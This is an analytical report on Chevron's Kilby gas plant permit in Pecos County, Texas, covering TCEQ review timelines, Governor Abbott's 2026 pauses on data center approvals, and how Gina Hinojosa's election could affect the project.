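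Rose and Guerra also say that TCEQ ignores cumulative impacts in air permit cases, which seems too strong given the agency's answers in the Fermi case. Residents complained that the review had left out other plants, including a Google facility 30 miles away. TCEQ replied that the full analysis does include nearby sources and background pollution. But that analysis covers each pollutant separately, and is required only if the pollutant's modeled level is high enough. The residents seem to have wanted TCEQ to judge how all the new plants together would affect their health, and the procedure has no step for that.

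Opponents of Kilby could also raise most of the other, more technical objections to Fermi's plant. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, doubted that the standard modeling software could handle 93 turbines at one site. TCEQ answered that the software's simplifications tend to overstate pollution. Residents also objected that the background readings came from monitors in El Paso, San Antonio, Dallas and Lubbock. The agency replied that reported emissions were higher around those monitors than around the site, so the readings were more likely to count against the applicant than for it. That is a reasonable defense of the method, but it won't satisfy residents who want to know what is in their local air.

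### How long comparable plants waited

Texas approves many smaller gas plants very quickly. According to Inside Climate News' *Developer Calls GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, the 'Largest Power Project'*, Misae Gas Power applied on 23 December to install 206 generators, totaling 519 megawatts, at a data center near San Antonio. TCEQ granted the permit 22 days later, on 14 January. The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026) found that regulators had let data centers start up hundreds of pollution sources with no public notice or environmental review. Kilby has gone through the slower, more public procedure, so it makes sense to compare it only with other very large plants.

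GW Ranch is the largest of them, at 7.65 gigawatts. TCEQ issued its permit in the last week of January 2026, allowing more than 12,000 tons of regulated pollutants a year in addition to the greenhouse gases. The permit shows that TCEQ is willing to approve a plant almost three times the size of Kilby in the same region. Inside Climate News does not give the filing date, so it is unclear how long the review took.

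Fermi's 5-to-6-gigawatt plant is the better guide to how long a permit takes. The commissioners probably voted on its permit in February 2026. Modern Power Systems reports that Fermi calls the permit the nation's second largest, which fits a vote soon after GW Ranch received the largest.

| Step | Fermi | Kilby |
|---|---|---|
| Application received | 1 August 2025 | 17 October 2025 |
| First notice | 27 August 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
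| Second notice | 4 November 2025 | By early June 2026 |
| Public meeting | 4 December 2025 | 10 June 2026 |
| Commissioners' vote | Probably February 2026 | Due 16 December 2026 |

Fermi's public meeting came 125 days after filing, and Kilby's came after 236 days. At Fermi's pace, Kilby would have had its permit by about May 2026, before Chevron signed the contract with Microsoft. The extra 111 days before Kilby's meeting had all passed months before the governor's order.

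The design change is the most likely cause. If Energy Forge One added 41 turbines after filing, it had to recalculate the emissions and repeat the modeling, and TCEQ's engineers had to check the new results. The company also had no customer until June, so it may not have pushed for a quick review.

### Where the permit stood in September and where it stands now

When the pause began on 21 September 2026, Kilby had a draft permit but no final permit, and fifteen weeks had passed since its public meeting. Fermi had probably waited about ten weeks between its meeting and the vote, so Kilby was already slower than Fermi at this last stage too.

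The staff probably kept working on the case during the pause. TCEQ's rules call for about five weeks' notice to the parties before the commissioners consider hearing requests, so the agency would have had to send notice by about 11 November for a vote on 16 December. It resumed data center permits on 16 November, according to Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026). If the clerk followed the rule, the pause may have delayed Kilby by less than eight weeks.

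TCEQ had not issued the permit by 20 November, when Newsroom America described the agenda, and it is very unlikely to do so before the commissioners meet on 16 December. At that meeting, they can reject any hearing requests and issue the permit, send the case to a judge, or put off the vote.

Approval looks like the most likely outcome. In the Fermi case, the commissioners denied every hearing request and granted the permits at one meeting, despite more than 300 comments. Public Citizen's *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns* reports that they did so against the advice of the Office of Public Interest Counsel, a part of TCEQ that represents the public in permit cases. They also rejected the neighbors' request over Sandow Lakes, in "literally 45 seconds," a spokesman for the neighbors told Inside Climate News.

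The commissioners do sometimes grant a hearing. By Public Citizen's count, TCEQ denied only 40 percent of hearing requests in 2025. But that figure isn't limited to gas plants, and many of the other requests probably came from people who lived much closer to the site than anyone lives to Kilby. The public interest counsel normally files a recommendation before the vote. A recommendation against a hearing would be a good sign for Chevron, but one in favor would be less informative, because the commissioners rejected that advice in Fermi's case and, by Public Citizen's count, in most of the requests they denied in 2025.

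If the commissioners approve the permit on 16 December, Chevron will have two weeks left to decide before the end of the year. A hearing would rule that out. When the commissioners granted one for Wolf Hollow III, a gas plant planned near Granbury, they allowed 180 days for it, according to Public Citizen. Opening the case beforehand and voting again afterward would take more time, so Kilby would be very unlikely to get its permit before late summer 2027. The first turbines would then have little chance of running by early 2028, because Chevron is not allowed to build the parts of the plant that emit pollution until it has the permit.

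Opponents who lose on 16 December can still go to court. A lawsuit does not normally suspend a permit unless a judge orders it, so Chevron could go ahead, but Joulent's lenders might wait to see whether anyone sues.

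## The state's pause on data center approvals, August to November 2026

Governor Abbott paused data center approvals twice in 2026, both times by writing to state agencies. The first pause, on connections, began on 3 August and did not affect Kilby. The second, on permits, began on 21 September and delayed Kilby's air permit until mid-November.

### The letters of June and August

Abbott sent his first letter about data centers on 10 June to PUC chairman Thomas Gleeson and ERCOT chief executive Pablo Vegas. It was mostly about household bills. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026), Abbott directed the PUC to make data centers pay for all the electric infrastructure they need and to start lowering households' transmission costs by 31 July. The two bodies had until 17 July to send him a joint memorandum. Texas Scorecard's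 *Abbott Directs Regulators To Make Data Centers Pay Their Own Infrastructure Costs* explains that he wanted to know what they could do under current law, where the law limited them and how it should change.

Gleeson replied on the day of the deadline. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reports that he listed the steps the PUC had already taken and said it would need new legislation to regulate the industry more fully. So Abbott knew the PUC's authority was limited when he wrote again 17 days later.

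The letter of 3 August ordered the PUC and ERCOT to audit every data center in the queue for a grid connection before any of them could go ahead, and to turn away any project that failed. In *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), the Office of the Texas Governor justified the order by the size of the queue. ERCOT had requests to connect more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the record demand on its grid, and data centers made up about 90 percent of that. Much of the requested capacity will never be built. K&L Gates' *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* (2026) calls a large share of the requests speculative. It gives as a second reason for the order that some data centers had not answered a PUC survey about their water and power use.

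ERCOT responded the same day by announcing that it would miss a 7 August deadline and ask the PUC for a formal exception, according to *Texas Gov. Abbott Directs Data Center Audit* (Thornton and Warner, 2026). By that date, it was due to give utilities a classification of the large connection requests that it planned to process together in a study called "Batch Zero." By late August, about 300 large data centers faced possible delays, according to *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026), but the order left out many other projects.

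Cobler (2026), in *Data center audit lacks specifics*, reported in mid-August that key details of the audit were still missing and that policy watchers doubted it would do much to slow the data center industry.

### Why the first pause missed Kilby and the second caught it

The August letter applied to data centers "advancing through ERCOT's interconnection process." Kilby would start without a grid connection, so it did not need the approvals that the letter had paused. According to TechSpot, projects that bring their own power were exempt. A campus in Pecos that wanted grid power would still have had to wait, because Pecos is inside ERCOT's territory.

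The contract with Microsoft allows for a grid connection later. If either company had already asked ERCOT for one, the Pecos campus would have been part of the review and subject to its questions. Even then, the connection pause would not have delayed the first turbines, which don't need the grid.

For seven weeks, a developer could avoid the governor's pause by building a gas plant. Abbott's September letter ended that option. The Gilmer Mirror's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune article, describes the new order as an apparent response to worries about such projects. Abbott told Kelly Keel, then TCEQ's executive director, to halt all permits for data centers until they had completed two audits, one by ERCOT and one by the Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply. He wrote that until then "no other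 state agency shall move forward with regulatory approvals related to data centers." The order halted Kilby's air permit, the only approval the project could not proceed without.

The order could be read as not covering Kilby, because it applied to permits "sought by data center projects" and the applicant, Energy Forge One, would run a power plant and no data center. TCEQ doesn't seem to have read it that narrowly. Thomas (2026) says in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* that his company, Cleanview, checks the state's air permit database every day and for almost two months saw no permits for gas plants meant to power data centers. Kilby was unlikely to get an exception because its single customer would be on the neighboring land, and on 1 October a Chevron executive described permitting as a source of delay for projects like it.

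### What legal force the letters had

A Texas governor has less direct control over state agencies than the word "directive" suggests. State law gives TCEQ the power to issue air permits. The governor appoints its three commissioners to overlapping six-year terms, but he can remove someone he appointed only with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The executive director, who received the September letter, works for the commissioners. The governor has similarly limited control over the PUC, and even less direct control over ERCOT, which answers to the PUC.

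The governor can suspend some state rules himself after declaring a disaster, but Abbott does not appear to have relied on that power here. His letters were closer to requests, though very strong ones, because he chose the agencies' chairs and decided whether to reappoint their members. The agencies complied at once. Gleeson says in The Daily Signal's *Abbott Orders Audit of Texas Data Centers, Pausing Future Grid Connections* (2026) that the PUC appreciated the directive and would make sure ERCOT carried it out.

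Abbott could influence developers without a letter or a legal requirement. After he called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods, the developer of one in Henderson County dropped its plans to acquire land, The Daily Signal reports.

The connection pause had the firmer legal basis of the two. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, customers that would draw 75 megawatts or more already had to meet special disclosure rules, and the PUC oversees their connection process. ERCOT also asked the PUC for an exception so that it could miss a deadline, which it would not have needed if the governor's letter had been enough to change the schedule.

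The permit pause was easier to challenge. The Texas Clean Air Act requires TCEQ to grant a permit within a reasonable time once an applicant shows that its plant would use the best available controls and that its emissions would not endanger health or property. The state of the grid is not part of that test. A court might still have accepted an eight-week pause as reasonable, because reviews of very large plants can take more than a year.

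Chevron might also have argued that TCEQ had missed a deadline under the federal Clean Air Act, which gives an agency one year from a completed application to grant or refuse a PSD permit. TCEQ had found Kilby's application administratively complete by 24 October 2025, so on the simplest count the year ended during the pause. But agencies often miss this deadline, and the change in Kilby's design may have restarted the one-year period. The usual remedy is a court order telling the agency to decide. Getting one could easily have taken longer than the pause lasted, and Chevron would have been suing the agency whose vote it needed.

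No lawsuit against either pause appears in the main press accounts. A smaller case could have gone unreported, but a lawsuit by a large developer would probably have made the news. The industry's public response was conciliatory. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said in Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott halts Texas data center approvals* (2026) that he hoped the audit would separate responsible companies from the rest. The sharper criticism came from people who wanted stronger action. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the August order "all hat and no cattle" and asked for "laws with teeth," according to TechSpot.

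Miller was right that the letters were a weak form of regulation, though they could still harm Chevron. A letter was enough for TCEQ to stop issuing permits. But the governor can end such a pause whenever he wants, without a vote or hearing.

### How the permit pause worked in practice

TCEQ and the governor's office described the pause differently. Abbott's press secretary, Andrew Mahaleris, said that it applied to approving permits and that no permits had been approved. TCEQ's interim executive director, Steven Schar, wrote to Abbott on 19 October that staff were screening pending applications and had paused any that fell under the order. An engineer could finish reviewing Kilby under Mahaleris's description, leaving only the final approval for later, but the review itself would stop under Schar's.

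Both statements appear in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (2026), an Inside Climate News article reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror. According to the article, two campaign groups, FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen, searched public records and found 35 actions that TCEQ took on data center projects after 21 September.

| TCEQ action | Number | Usual effect |
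|---|---|---|
| Fast-tracked an application or assigned an engineer | 14 | Moves the review along but authorizes nothing |
| Approved stormwater coverage | 11 | Lets construction work begin |
| Certified an emissions estimate | 7 | Makes a promised cap on emissions binding |
| Issued a public notice | 3 | Opens or announces a stage of public comment |

Most of these actions could have happened under a pause that covered only approvals. On 22 September, the day after the order, TCEQ mailed notices of preliminary approval for three large projects: NRG's Prairie Energy Center, VoltaGrid's ABI-1 power plant and Nexus's self-powered data center in Hubbard. Staff had presumably prepared those notices before they saw the letter. That explanation fits Edged Energy's application for generators in Dallas less well, because it arrived on 6 October, more than two weeks after the order, and an engineer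 had completed the initial review by 9 October.

The 11 stormwater approvals breached the pause and contradicted the press secretary's claim that nothing had been approved. They included coverage for Crusoe's campus in Abilene and EdgeConneX's Cedar Creek campus. A builder whose project will disturb five acres or more normally files a form accepting TCEQ's standard terms for runoff, and the electronic system grants coverage almost immediately, without an engineer looking at it. The approvals probably went through because nobody had changed that system to hold back data centers.

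*Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026) reported on 20 October that TCEQ at first said it was complying with the order. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reported that the agency then suspended 17 construction approvals, six more than the number of stormwater approvals the campaigners had counted. TCEQ also shut down its automated filing system and made applicants, including builders unconnected to data centers, send in paper forms for staff to check.

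Kilby's earthworks had begun by 1 October, so the developers probably obtained their stormwater coverage before the pause. In that case, TCEQ would have had no reason to suspend it. The gap in the pause did not help Kilby get its air permit, which is not issued automatically by computer. Cleanview's daily checks suggest that the pause stopped all approvals for the on-site gas plants, even while construction permits were still getting through.

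TCEQ's actions fit the first description of the pause better than the second, at least until mid-October. Staff probably kept working on Kilby's application too, since it has a December meeting date.

### What ERCOT asked and how many projects answered

The ERCOT review was supposed to provide the information that justified both pauses. Abbott's August letter listed five subjects that every data center had to report on.

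1. All the tax breaks, grants and other public money it received or expected.
2. Its annual and peak electricity use, and any power plant it was building or buying.
3. Its annual and peak water use, where the water would come from and how it would cool its computers.
4. What it was doing for its neighbors about noise, light, traffic and emergencies, and how far its buildings would stand from their property.
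5. Who owned and controlled it.

ERCOT sent the questions to 465 projects, and 433 (93 percent) had replied by 5 November. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), another reprint from the Texas Tribune, quotes ERCOT's view that this was enough for "a statistically meaningful analysis for the final report."

The response to ERCOT was far better than the state usually got. As few as 28 percent of data centers had answered a mandatory survey of their water use, and on 14 September Abbott told the Water Development Board to penalize those that hadn't. Developers had more reason to answer ERCOT because they risked losing their grid connections if they ignored it.

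The answers may be inaccurate despite the high response rate, because developers were reporting on themselves and many of the questions concerned projects that do not exist yet. An estimate of peak water use in 2030 is partly a guess, and a company hoping for a connection has an incentive to guess low. Abbott called the exercise a "comprehensive verification and audit," but the published update describes collecting the answers and includes little about checking them. The 93 percent is a share of projects, so the 32 missing ones could account for much more than 7 percent of the power if they were unusually large.

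By the end of November, ERCOT had published only the update. It plans to give its full findings to the PUC on 10 December and discuss them at the PUC's meeting on 17 December. TCEQ's commissioners are due to consider Kilby on 16 December, so they could have the report by then. It would have little legal bearing on their decision, because an air permit does not depend on a project's tax breaks or water supply, but a damaging report could make it easier for them to postpone a vote.

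### How the permit pause ended

On Friday 13 November, ten days after the election, Abbott's office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information about data centers' effects on communities. TCEQ was issuing permits again by Monday. Its spokesperson, Laura Lopez, said the agency had "resumed its normal permit review process." According to Public Citizen, the agency made no general announcement. The Texas Tribune published the news on Tuesday 17 November.

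Abbott had set a stricter condition in September, when he wrote that TCEQ would issue no permits until data centers had completed both audits. By 13 November ERCOT had most of the answers but had not published a report, and effects on communities were only one of the subjects he had asked about. The notice, as the Texas Tribune describes it, also contains nothing about the water audit. Abbott was free to relax a condition he had set himself, but the way the pause ended shows that the progress of the audits was a poor guide to its timing.

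Public Citizen objected that TCEQ had resumed approvals without publishing ERCOT's results or saying how it would use them. Kathryn Guerra, who runs the group's campaign on TCEQ, accused the agency's leaders of "unilaterally issuing data center permits," and the group called on the commissioners to resign. The complaint about the missing results is fair, because Abbott had said in September that TCEQ needed to consider the information in future permits, and it could not have considered findings that ERCOT had not yet finished.

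Even with the report in hand, TCEQ would have had trouble using it. Lopez said the agency would judge applications under existing state and federal law, and most of what ERCOT asked about lies outside the air permit rules. The pause therefore changed only when TCEQ issued permits, and the legal test for Kilby is the same in December as it was in September.

SpaceX received one of the first permits after the pause, for a 35-turbine gas plant of about 750 megawatts. The plant would serve a $24 billion data center project at Starbase, in far south Texas. Scott (2026), in the online Foreign Policy Journal, says the permit came 24 days early, presumably compared with TCEQ's own target date. No better-known outlet seems to have reported that figure.

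SpaceX's permit is weak evidence of how fast TCEQ will handle Kilby. The 956 Report found in SpaceX's filing that the company had capped its emissions just below a federal threshold so it could avoid the long federal review. The American College of Environmental Lawyers explains that Texas has a standard permit that lets a smaller plant register and get approval within weeks, without a public hearing on that plant. SpaceX may have used that route or a similar one, but Kilby is too large to do so.

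Thomas counted 2.9 gigawatts of on-site gas plants that TCEQ approved within days of restarting, a little more than Kilby's capacity. More than 2 gigawatts of that was for projects other than SpaceX's. TCEQ could not have done all the engineering for those permits over a weekend, so the staff must have had them nearly ready. This is further evidence that reviews continued during the pause.

### What 53 days means for Chevron's decision

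The pause lasted 53 days, from 21 September to 13 November. If Chevron had planned to decide on 31 December 2026 and the pause delayed the decision by its full length, the new date would be 22 February 2027. If the pause is counted until 16 November, when permitting resumed, the delay would be 56 days and the new date 25 February.

This is consistent with the October report that the decision could slip into 2027, and it suggests a delay of weeks. Even a delay that short could matter, because it would put the decision after the new governor takes office on 19 January.

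The calculation assumes that all work on Kilby's permit stopped for 53 days, which it probably did not, and that Chevron had no time to spare. If the pause did delay the commissioners' vote by the full 53 days, they might otherwise have voted as early as 24 October instead of at their meeting on 16 December. Chevron would then have had 68 days left in the year to sign its construction contracts and put the project to its board. It now has 15 days after the vote, including Christmas. Even on this pessimistic count, the pause used up most of the time Chevron would have had after the vote but did not by itself make a decision in December impossible.

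A pause can also delay a project for longer than the pause itself. A builder's price offer may expire, or lenders may stop work until they see a permit. There is no sign that either has happened at Kilby, but the companies would have little reason to announce it.

Nobody could have made this calculation on 1 October, when the pause was ten days old and had no end date. If Abbott had waited for ERCOT's finished report on 10 December, the pause would have lasted 80 days, and the same calculation would give 21 March 2027. He could also have waited even longer, for the water audit.

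### What the pauses did to other Texas projects

Developers who wanted grid power have lost more time than Chevron. The state paused their approvals on 3 August, and neither the Texas Tribune nor Mesa reported in November that the pause had ended. If it continues until ERCOT's report on 10 December, it will have lasted 129 days.

Most of the published detail about the harm comes from law firms advising clients in August. Seyfarth's *Texas Pauses Pending Data Center Grid Interconnections for Project-by-Project Audit* (2026) treats timing as the immediate problem, since a late connection can disrupt the purchase of a site. Thornton and Warner add that it can also disrupt financing and equipment orders. A developer may have agreed to buy land by a certain date, expecting ERCOT to have classified its project by then. When ERCOT missed the August deadline, such a developer had to buy the land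 without knowing whether it would get power, negotiate for more time, or abandon the purchase.

Troutman Pepper Locke advised companies to check whether their contracts covered such an event. Many contracts have a "force majeure" clause, which excuses a party when something outside its control prevents it from performing. Others have a "change in law" clause, which determines who pays when the rules change. The firm thought coverage would depend on each contract's wording. The letters' weak legal status makes a claim harder, because a company might have to argue that a letter from the governor, with no new statute or regulation behind it, had changed the law.

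These warnings came from firms that sell advice on such problems. Holland & Knight, where Thornton and Warner work, used the same alert to invite developers into a new trade association that its lobbyists had set up. Published sources contain much less about actual losses. The Henderson County developer withdrew before the August letter, so the pause did not cause the withdrawal.

The pause seems to have done modest and brief damage to projects with their own power plants. NRG, VoltaGrid and Nexus had preliminary approvals in September but had to wait for final ones. The companies behind the 2.9 gigawatts approved in November lost about eight weeks at most. Suspending the 17 construction approvals may have done more damage while it lasted, because contractors who have to stop work must still pay for crews and machines.

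Some of the delay in Texas comes from local opposition rather than from either letter. Martin (2026) reported in *Texas Used to Be 'the Best Place' to Build Data Centers* at the end of October that this opposition was forcing developers to ask communities for permission, which they had rarely needed before. Kilby faces less opposition than most projects because few people live near it.

Of the two pauses, Abbott ended the one on permits first, which made on-site power the quicker choice for developers again, at least until his successor takes office. In early December 2026, a data center with its own gas plant could get its permits, while one that wanted to use the grid was apparently still waiting for ERCOT. Abbott had extended his pause in September partly to stop developers from getting around it with on-site power.

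## The election, the new governor and the 2027 legislature

Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic state representative who beat Abbott on 3 November, takes office on 19 January 2027. TCEQ's commissioners are due to vote on Kilby's air permit on 16 December 2026. Hinojosa has promised to stop data center approvals again, so Chevron has a strong reason to get the permit while Abbott is still governor.

### Why Abbott turned on an industry he had courted

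Texas first exempted data centers from its sales tax in 2013. Two years later Abbott, who had just become governor, signed a law that gave large projects the exemption for 20 years. Mesa reports that Abbott called the state the "epicenter of AI development" as late as November 2025, at an event for a $40 billion Google investment.

By then the tax break had become expensive. The original estimate of its cost was nearly $15 million for 2014 to 2015, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas Senate Committee members review law on tax breaks for data centers* (2026). Cobler and Mahajan (2026) put the cost at more than $1 billion a year in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*.

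People who lived near the projects also worried about water, the reliability of the grid, their electricity bills, noise, and exhaust from generators. *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* (Kearney and Crooks, 2026) quotes Brandon Rottinghaus, a political scientist at the University of Houston, who said that data centers "connect economic development to everyday concerns." Kilby would avoid some of these complaints because it would start without a grid connection, use brackish water and have few neighbors. But it would burn gas on site to avoid relying on the grid, which makes the pollution complaint worse.

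Texas counties generally have no power to zone land, so rural residents could do little through local government and had to turn to the governor and the legislature. Hill County passed what appears to be the state's first county moratorium on data centers. In June 2026, after a lawsuit, it replaced the moratorium with a checklist for developers, according to *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026).

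The issue also split Abbott's party. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Rena Schroeder asked a Republican meeting in Falls County in March to propose a data center ban at the state convention. The other attendees would accept only regulations, and she left the party. The newspaper counted at least 82 data center projects, nearly 60 percent of the total, in Republican-held districts that had voted for Trump.

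Abbott therefore had many supporters living near these projects, but the count doesn't show that developers favored Republican areas. The share of projects in Republican districts roughly matched the share of districts Republicans held, which at the time was 59 percent in the Texas House and about two thirds of the state's seats in Congress.

Abbott changed course over the summer. On 10 June he recommended that the legislature regulate the data center industry. Martinez (2026), in *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*, describes this as a striking step for a Republican governor of Texas. At a campaign stop in Bullard on 30 June, he called for banning AI data centers from rural neighborhoods and ending the centers' tax break. FOX 26 Houston's *Hinojosa urges Gov. Abbott to pause new data centers until lawmakers act* quotes him saying developers must "bring their own power,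 use their own water."

Kilby seemed to meet both conditions, at least for the power plant, but Abbott stopped its permit in September. Developers therefore have reason to be cautious about Hinojosa's promises, because a project can meet a politician's requests in July and still be subject to an order in September.

### What the polls asked

Voters disliked data centers by large margins in 2026, but the pollsters asked different people about different things.

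| Poll | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | Americans nationwide | An AI data center in their own community | 65% opposed |
| University of Houston, October | Likely Texas voters | Limits on the number of data centers in the state | 79% in favor |
| Reuters/Ipsos, election week | Registered voters | Limiting construction of data centers for AI | 42% called it very important or their most important issue |
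| NBC/SSRS exit poll, November | Voters nationwide | A new data center in their own community | 76% opposed |

The Quinnipiac and NBC figures look like a rise of 11 points in eight months. Some of that rise may be real, but midterm voters differ from the whole population, and the two pollsters reach people in different ways. Polls also tend to find high opposition to almost any large industrial building in the respondent's own community, but many of the same people might accept a plant in the desert 26 miles from Pecos.

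Only the University of Houston asked specifically about Texas. It found that nearly four in five likely voters support a limit on data centers, which is a good indication of what the legislature will feel free to do in 2027. The result does little to explain how people chose between Abbott and Hinojosa, because both candidates wanted limits.

The Reuters/Ipsos result comes closest to measuring whether data centers could affect how people vote, but a respondent who called them "very important" could still have cared more about another issue.

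### Where the parties and the industry stood

Abbott defended his policy as making the industry pay its way. In *Texas Governor's Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate*, his spokesman told The Daily Signal that regulators would refuse a grid connection to any project that took power or water Texans needed or disrupted a rural community. He added that Abbott would work with the legislature to turn these standards into law, so Abbott, too, was proposing new statutes for 2027.

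Hinojosa's campaign website called a temporary moratorium "a scam", saying Abbott would probably lift it on 4 November, the day after the election. He ended the permit pause nine days later, on 13 November. The timing supports her view that the pause was mainly for the campaign, but doesn't prove it. ERCOT had by then heard from most of the projects, which could also explain why he ended the pause. Miller, the agriculture commissioner and a Republican like Abbott, had also dismissed the August order as too weak.

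She also blamed Abbott for the boom. After data center companies praised his plan, she accused him in her campaign's *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott’s Data Center Plan* (2026) of taking millions of dollars from their chief executives, and said that "guidelines from the governor aren't laws." The companies' praise suggests they thought they could accept his rules, or at least preferred them to hers.

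President Trump criticized Abbott from the other side, calling the pause a mistake. After the election he said he would work with states that want the projects, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). Chevron has already chosen its site, so that offer is of little use to it, and the president can't order TCEQ to approve a plant.

The industry's main argument was that a pause would drive investment away for good. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN figure that Texas is due to receive a quarter of the country's planned AI construction. Kearney and Crooks write that Abbott's August order had already put tens of billions of dollars of projects in jeopardy and raised doubts about whether developers would get back hundreds of millions in deposits for grid connections. Yet after Hinojosa won, the Data Center Coalition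 said that its members would keep building in the state. A trade group would be unlikely to say otherwise, but the statement weakens the industry's argument.

In July, Blankley (2026) reported in *Texas Senators backtrack on voting for bill enabling rapid data center expansion* that some Republican legislators were also withdrawing support for data center tax breaks they had voted for. The Senate finance committee held a hearing on the exemption that month.

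### Whether data centers decided the election

Hinojosa had 56 percent of the vote on election night, according to Radcliffe's *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream* (2026). If that share held, she won by at least 12 points. Summer polls had shown Abbott ahead by 6 or 7. Hinojosa is the first Democrat elected governor of Texas since 1990, according to AP's *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset* (2026).

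*Democrats’ Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform* (Martin and Baddour, 2026) attributes the election result "in part" to public outrage over data centers. Candidates were not talking about data centers when Hinojosa began her campaign in 2025, according to *‘The most cross-partisan issue I’ve ever seen in my life’* (Levy, 2026). By the last weeks of the campaign, she was promising to "stop the data center takeover."

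Transformer, a publication about AI policy, however, found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026). Calvin Jillson, a political scientist at Southern Methodist University, also offered an explanation other than AI. He told Radcliffe before the result that Abbott had done "nothing in particular wrong" except belong visibly to the Republican Party.

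The skeptics have the better case. A swing of 18 points or more from the summer polls is far too large to have come from one issue on which the candidates partly agreed. Democrats also did well in contests where data centers mattered much less. They beat the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, gained at least 14 seats in the Texas House, and won both houses of Congress by wide margins. A national backlash against Republicans explains all these results.

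Abbott may still have lost rural votes because of data centers. Rottinghaus said polls showed people in rural counties were unhappy with the spread of these projects. Researchers could check for an effect on the vote by comparing the swing in precincts near proposed data centers with the swing in similar precincts elsewhere. If the swing was no larger near the projects, the issue probably changed few votes.

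The winners' beliefs about why they won matter more for Kilby than the actual reason. Hinojosa campaigned on a moratorium and won easily, so she has good reason to think voters expect one.

### What Hinojosa has promised

Hinojosa has worded the promise in slightly different ways. In July 2026 she asked Abbott for an emergency executive order to stop data centers until the legislature met (Hinojosa campaign, *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). Before the election she said she would ban all data center approvals until the legislature passed laws "to protect Texans, so that Texans have a seat at the table." On her website, she promises an "immediate moratorium" until "real protections" are in place.

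The difference matters because the legislature meets on 12 January, a week before she takes office. Under the July wording, a moratorium would end before she could impose it. Under the later versions, it would last until laws passed, and she would judge whether those laws were good enough. Chevron should plan for the later versions. The Dispute Index reported on 7 November, after her victory, that she still intended to pause approvals until lawmakers acted.

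Hinojosa has said less about what the moratorium would cover. It could apply only to data centers, or also to the power plants that serve them, as Abbott's September order did. It could also exempt applications that TCEQ had nearly finished. Either choice could decide whether the order stops Kilby, because the plant's applicant is separate from the data center's and its application has been under way for a long time. Hinojosa is unlikely to leave out on-site power, a gap that Abbott had to close in September.

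She seems to want to change how developers build. Reece's (2026) blog post *Post-election data centers* quotes an interview from a few days before the election, in which she said her priority was to let communities decide "if and how" data centers come in. She wants laws that would require developers to hire union workers, protect local water supplies and stop using nondisclosure agreements to keep projects secret.

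The union requirement gives Hinojosa a reason to end a moratorium eventually. Marsden (2026), in *Gina Hinojosa appoints Republican in first move as governor-elect*, reports that her transition team is co-led by Ryan Pollock, who runs the state council of building trades unions. The unions' members build power plants and data centers, so they would gain from a law that reserved this work for them, but not from a long halt to construction.

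Hinojosa has also been reassuring business. Scott (2026) writes in *Texas Democrats Hold Sweeping Appointment Power Over Business Courts And Regulators* that she and other senior Democrats spent three weeks after the election talking to companies and put people friendly to industry on their transition teams. The article is short, and no larger outlet seems to have confirmed all of it. Scott also reports that in her first week as governor-elect, Hinojosa asked the Texas Parks and Wildlife Commission to postpone a vote on giving part of a state park to SpaceX, which is less reassuring for Chevron.

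She could make the same kind of request to TCEQ before 16 December. There is no report that she has done so for Kilby, and Abbott's appointees would not have to agree.

### Her power over the regulators

On 19 January Abbott's appointees will still hold all three seats at TCEQ. Hinojosa can't remove them because she didn't appoint them, so she has to wait for seats to open.

The first term to end is that of the chair, Brooke Paup, on 31 August 2027 (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Names Paup Chair Of Texas Commission On Environmental Quality*, 2025). Catarina Gonzales's term ends two years later, also within Hinojosa's four years. These dates are consistent with Guajardo's statement in *What the Texas blue wave could mean* (2026) that Hinojosa could appoint at least two new commissioners.

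A third seat might open sooner. Abbott appointed Tonya Miller in October 2025 to a term that runs until August 2031, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Miller To Texas Commission On Environmental Quality* (2025). Because he appointed her after the last regular session, the Senate probably still has to confirm her in 2027, which takes two thirds of the senators present. Republicans held fewer than 21 of the 31 seats even before the election, so Democrats could block her if they voted together and every senator attended. Republicans could block Hinojosa's nominees in the same way.

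Commissioners whom the governor appoints between sessions can usually start work before the Senate votes on them. Gonzales joined in February 2024, and the Senate confirmed her in May 2025, according to TCEQ's *Texas Senate confirms Chairwoman Brooke Paup and Commissioner Catarina Gonzales* (2025). Hinojosa's replacement for Paup could therefore start voting on permits by September 2027. But Hinojosa will not have appointed a majority of the commission until 2029 unless Miller loses her seat or someone resigns.

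Hinojosa's moratorium would be legally weaker than Abbott's pause in one respect, because she would be writing to people she had not chosen, while Abbott wrote to people he had chosen and could reappoint. Her remark that a governor's guidelines aren't laws would also apply to her letter.

She could still press them, because the governor chooses which commissioner is chair and can veto individual items in the state budget, including money for TCEQ. Agencies also tend to avoid open fights with a governor who has just won by a wide margin. TCEQ would probably comply with a pause at first, especially if it seemed likely to last only a few months.

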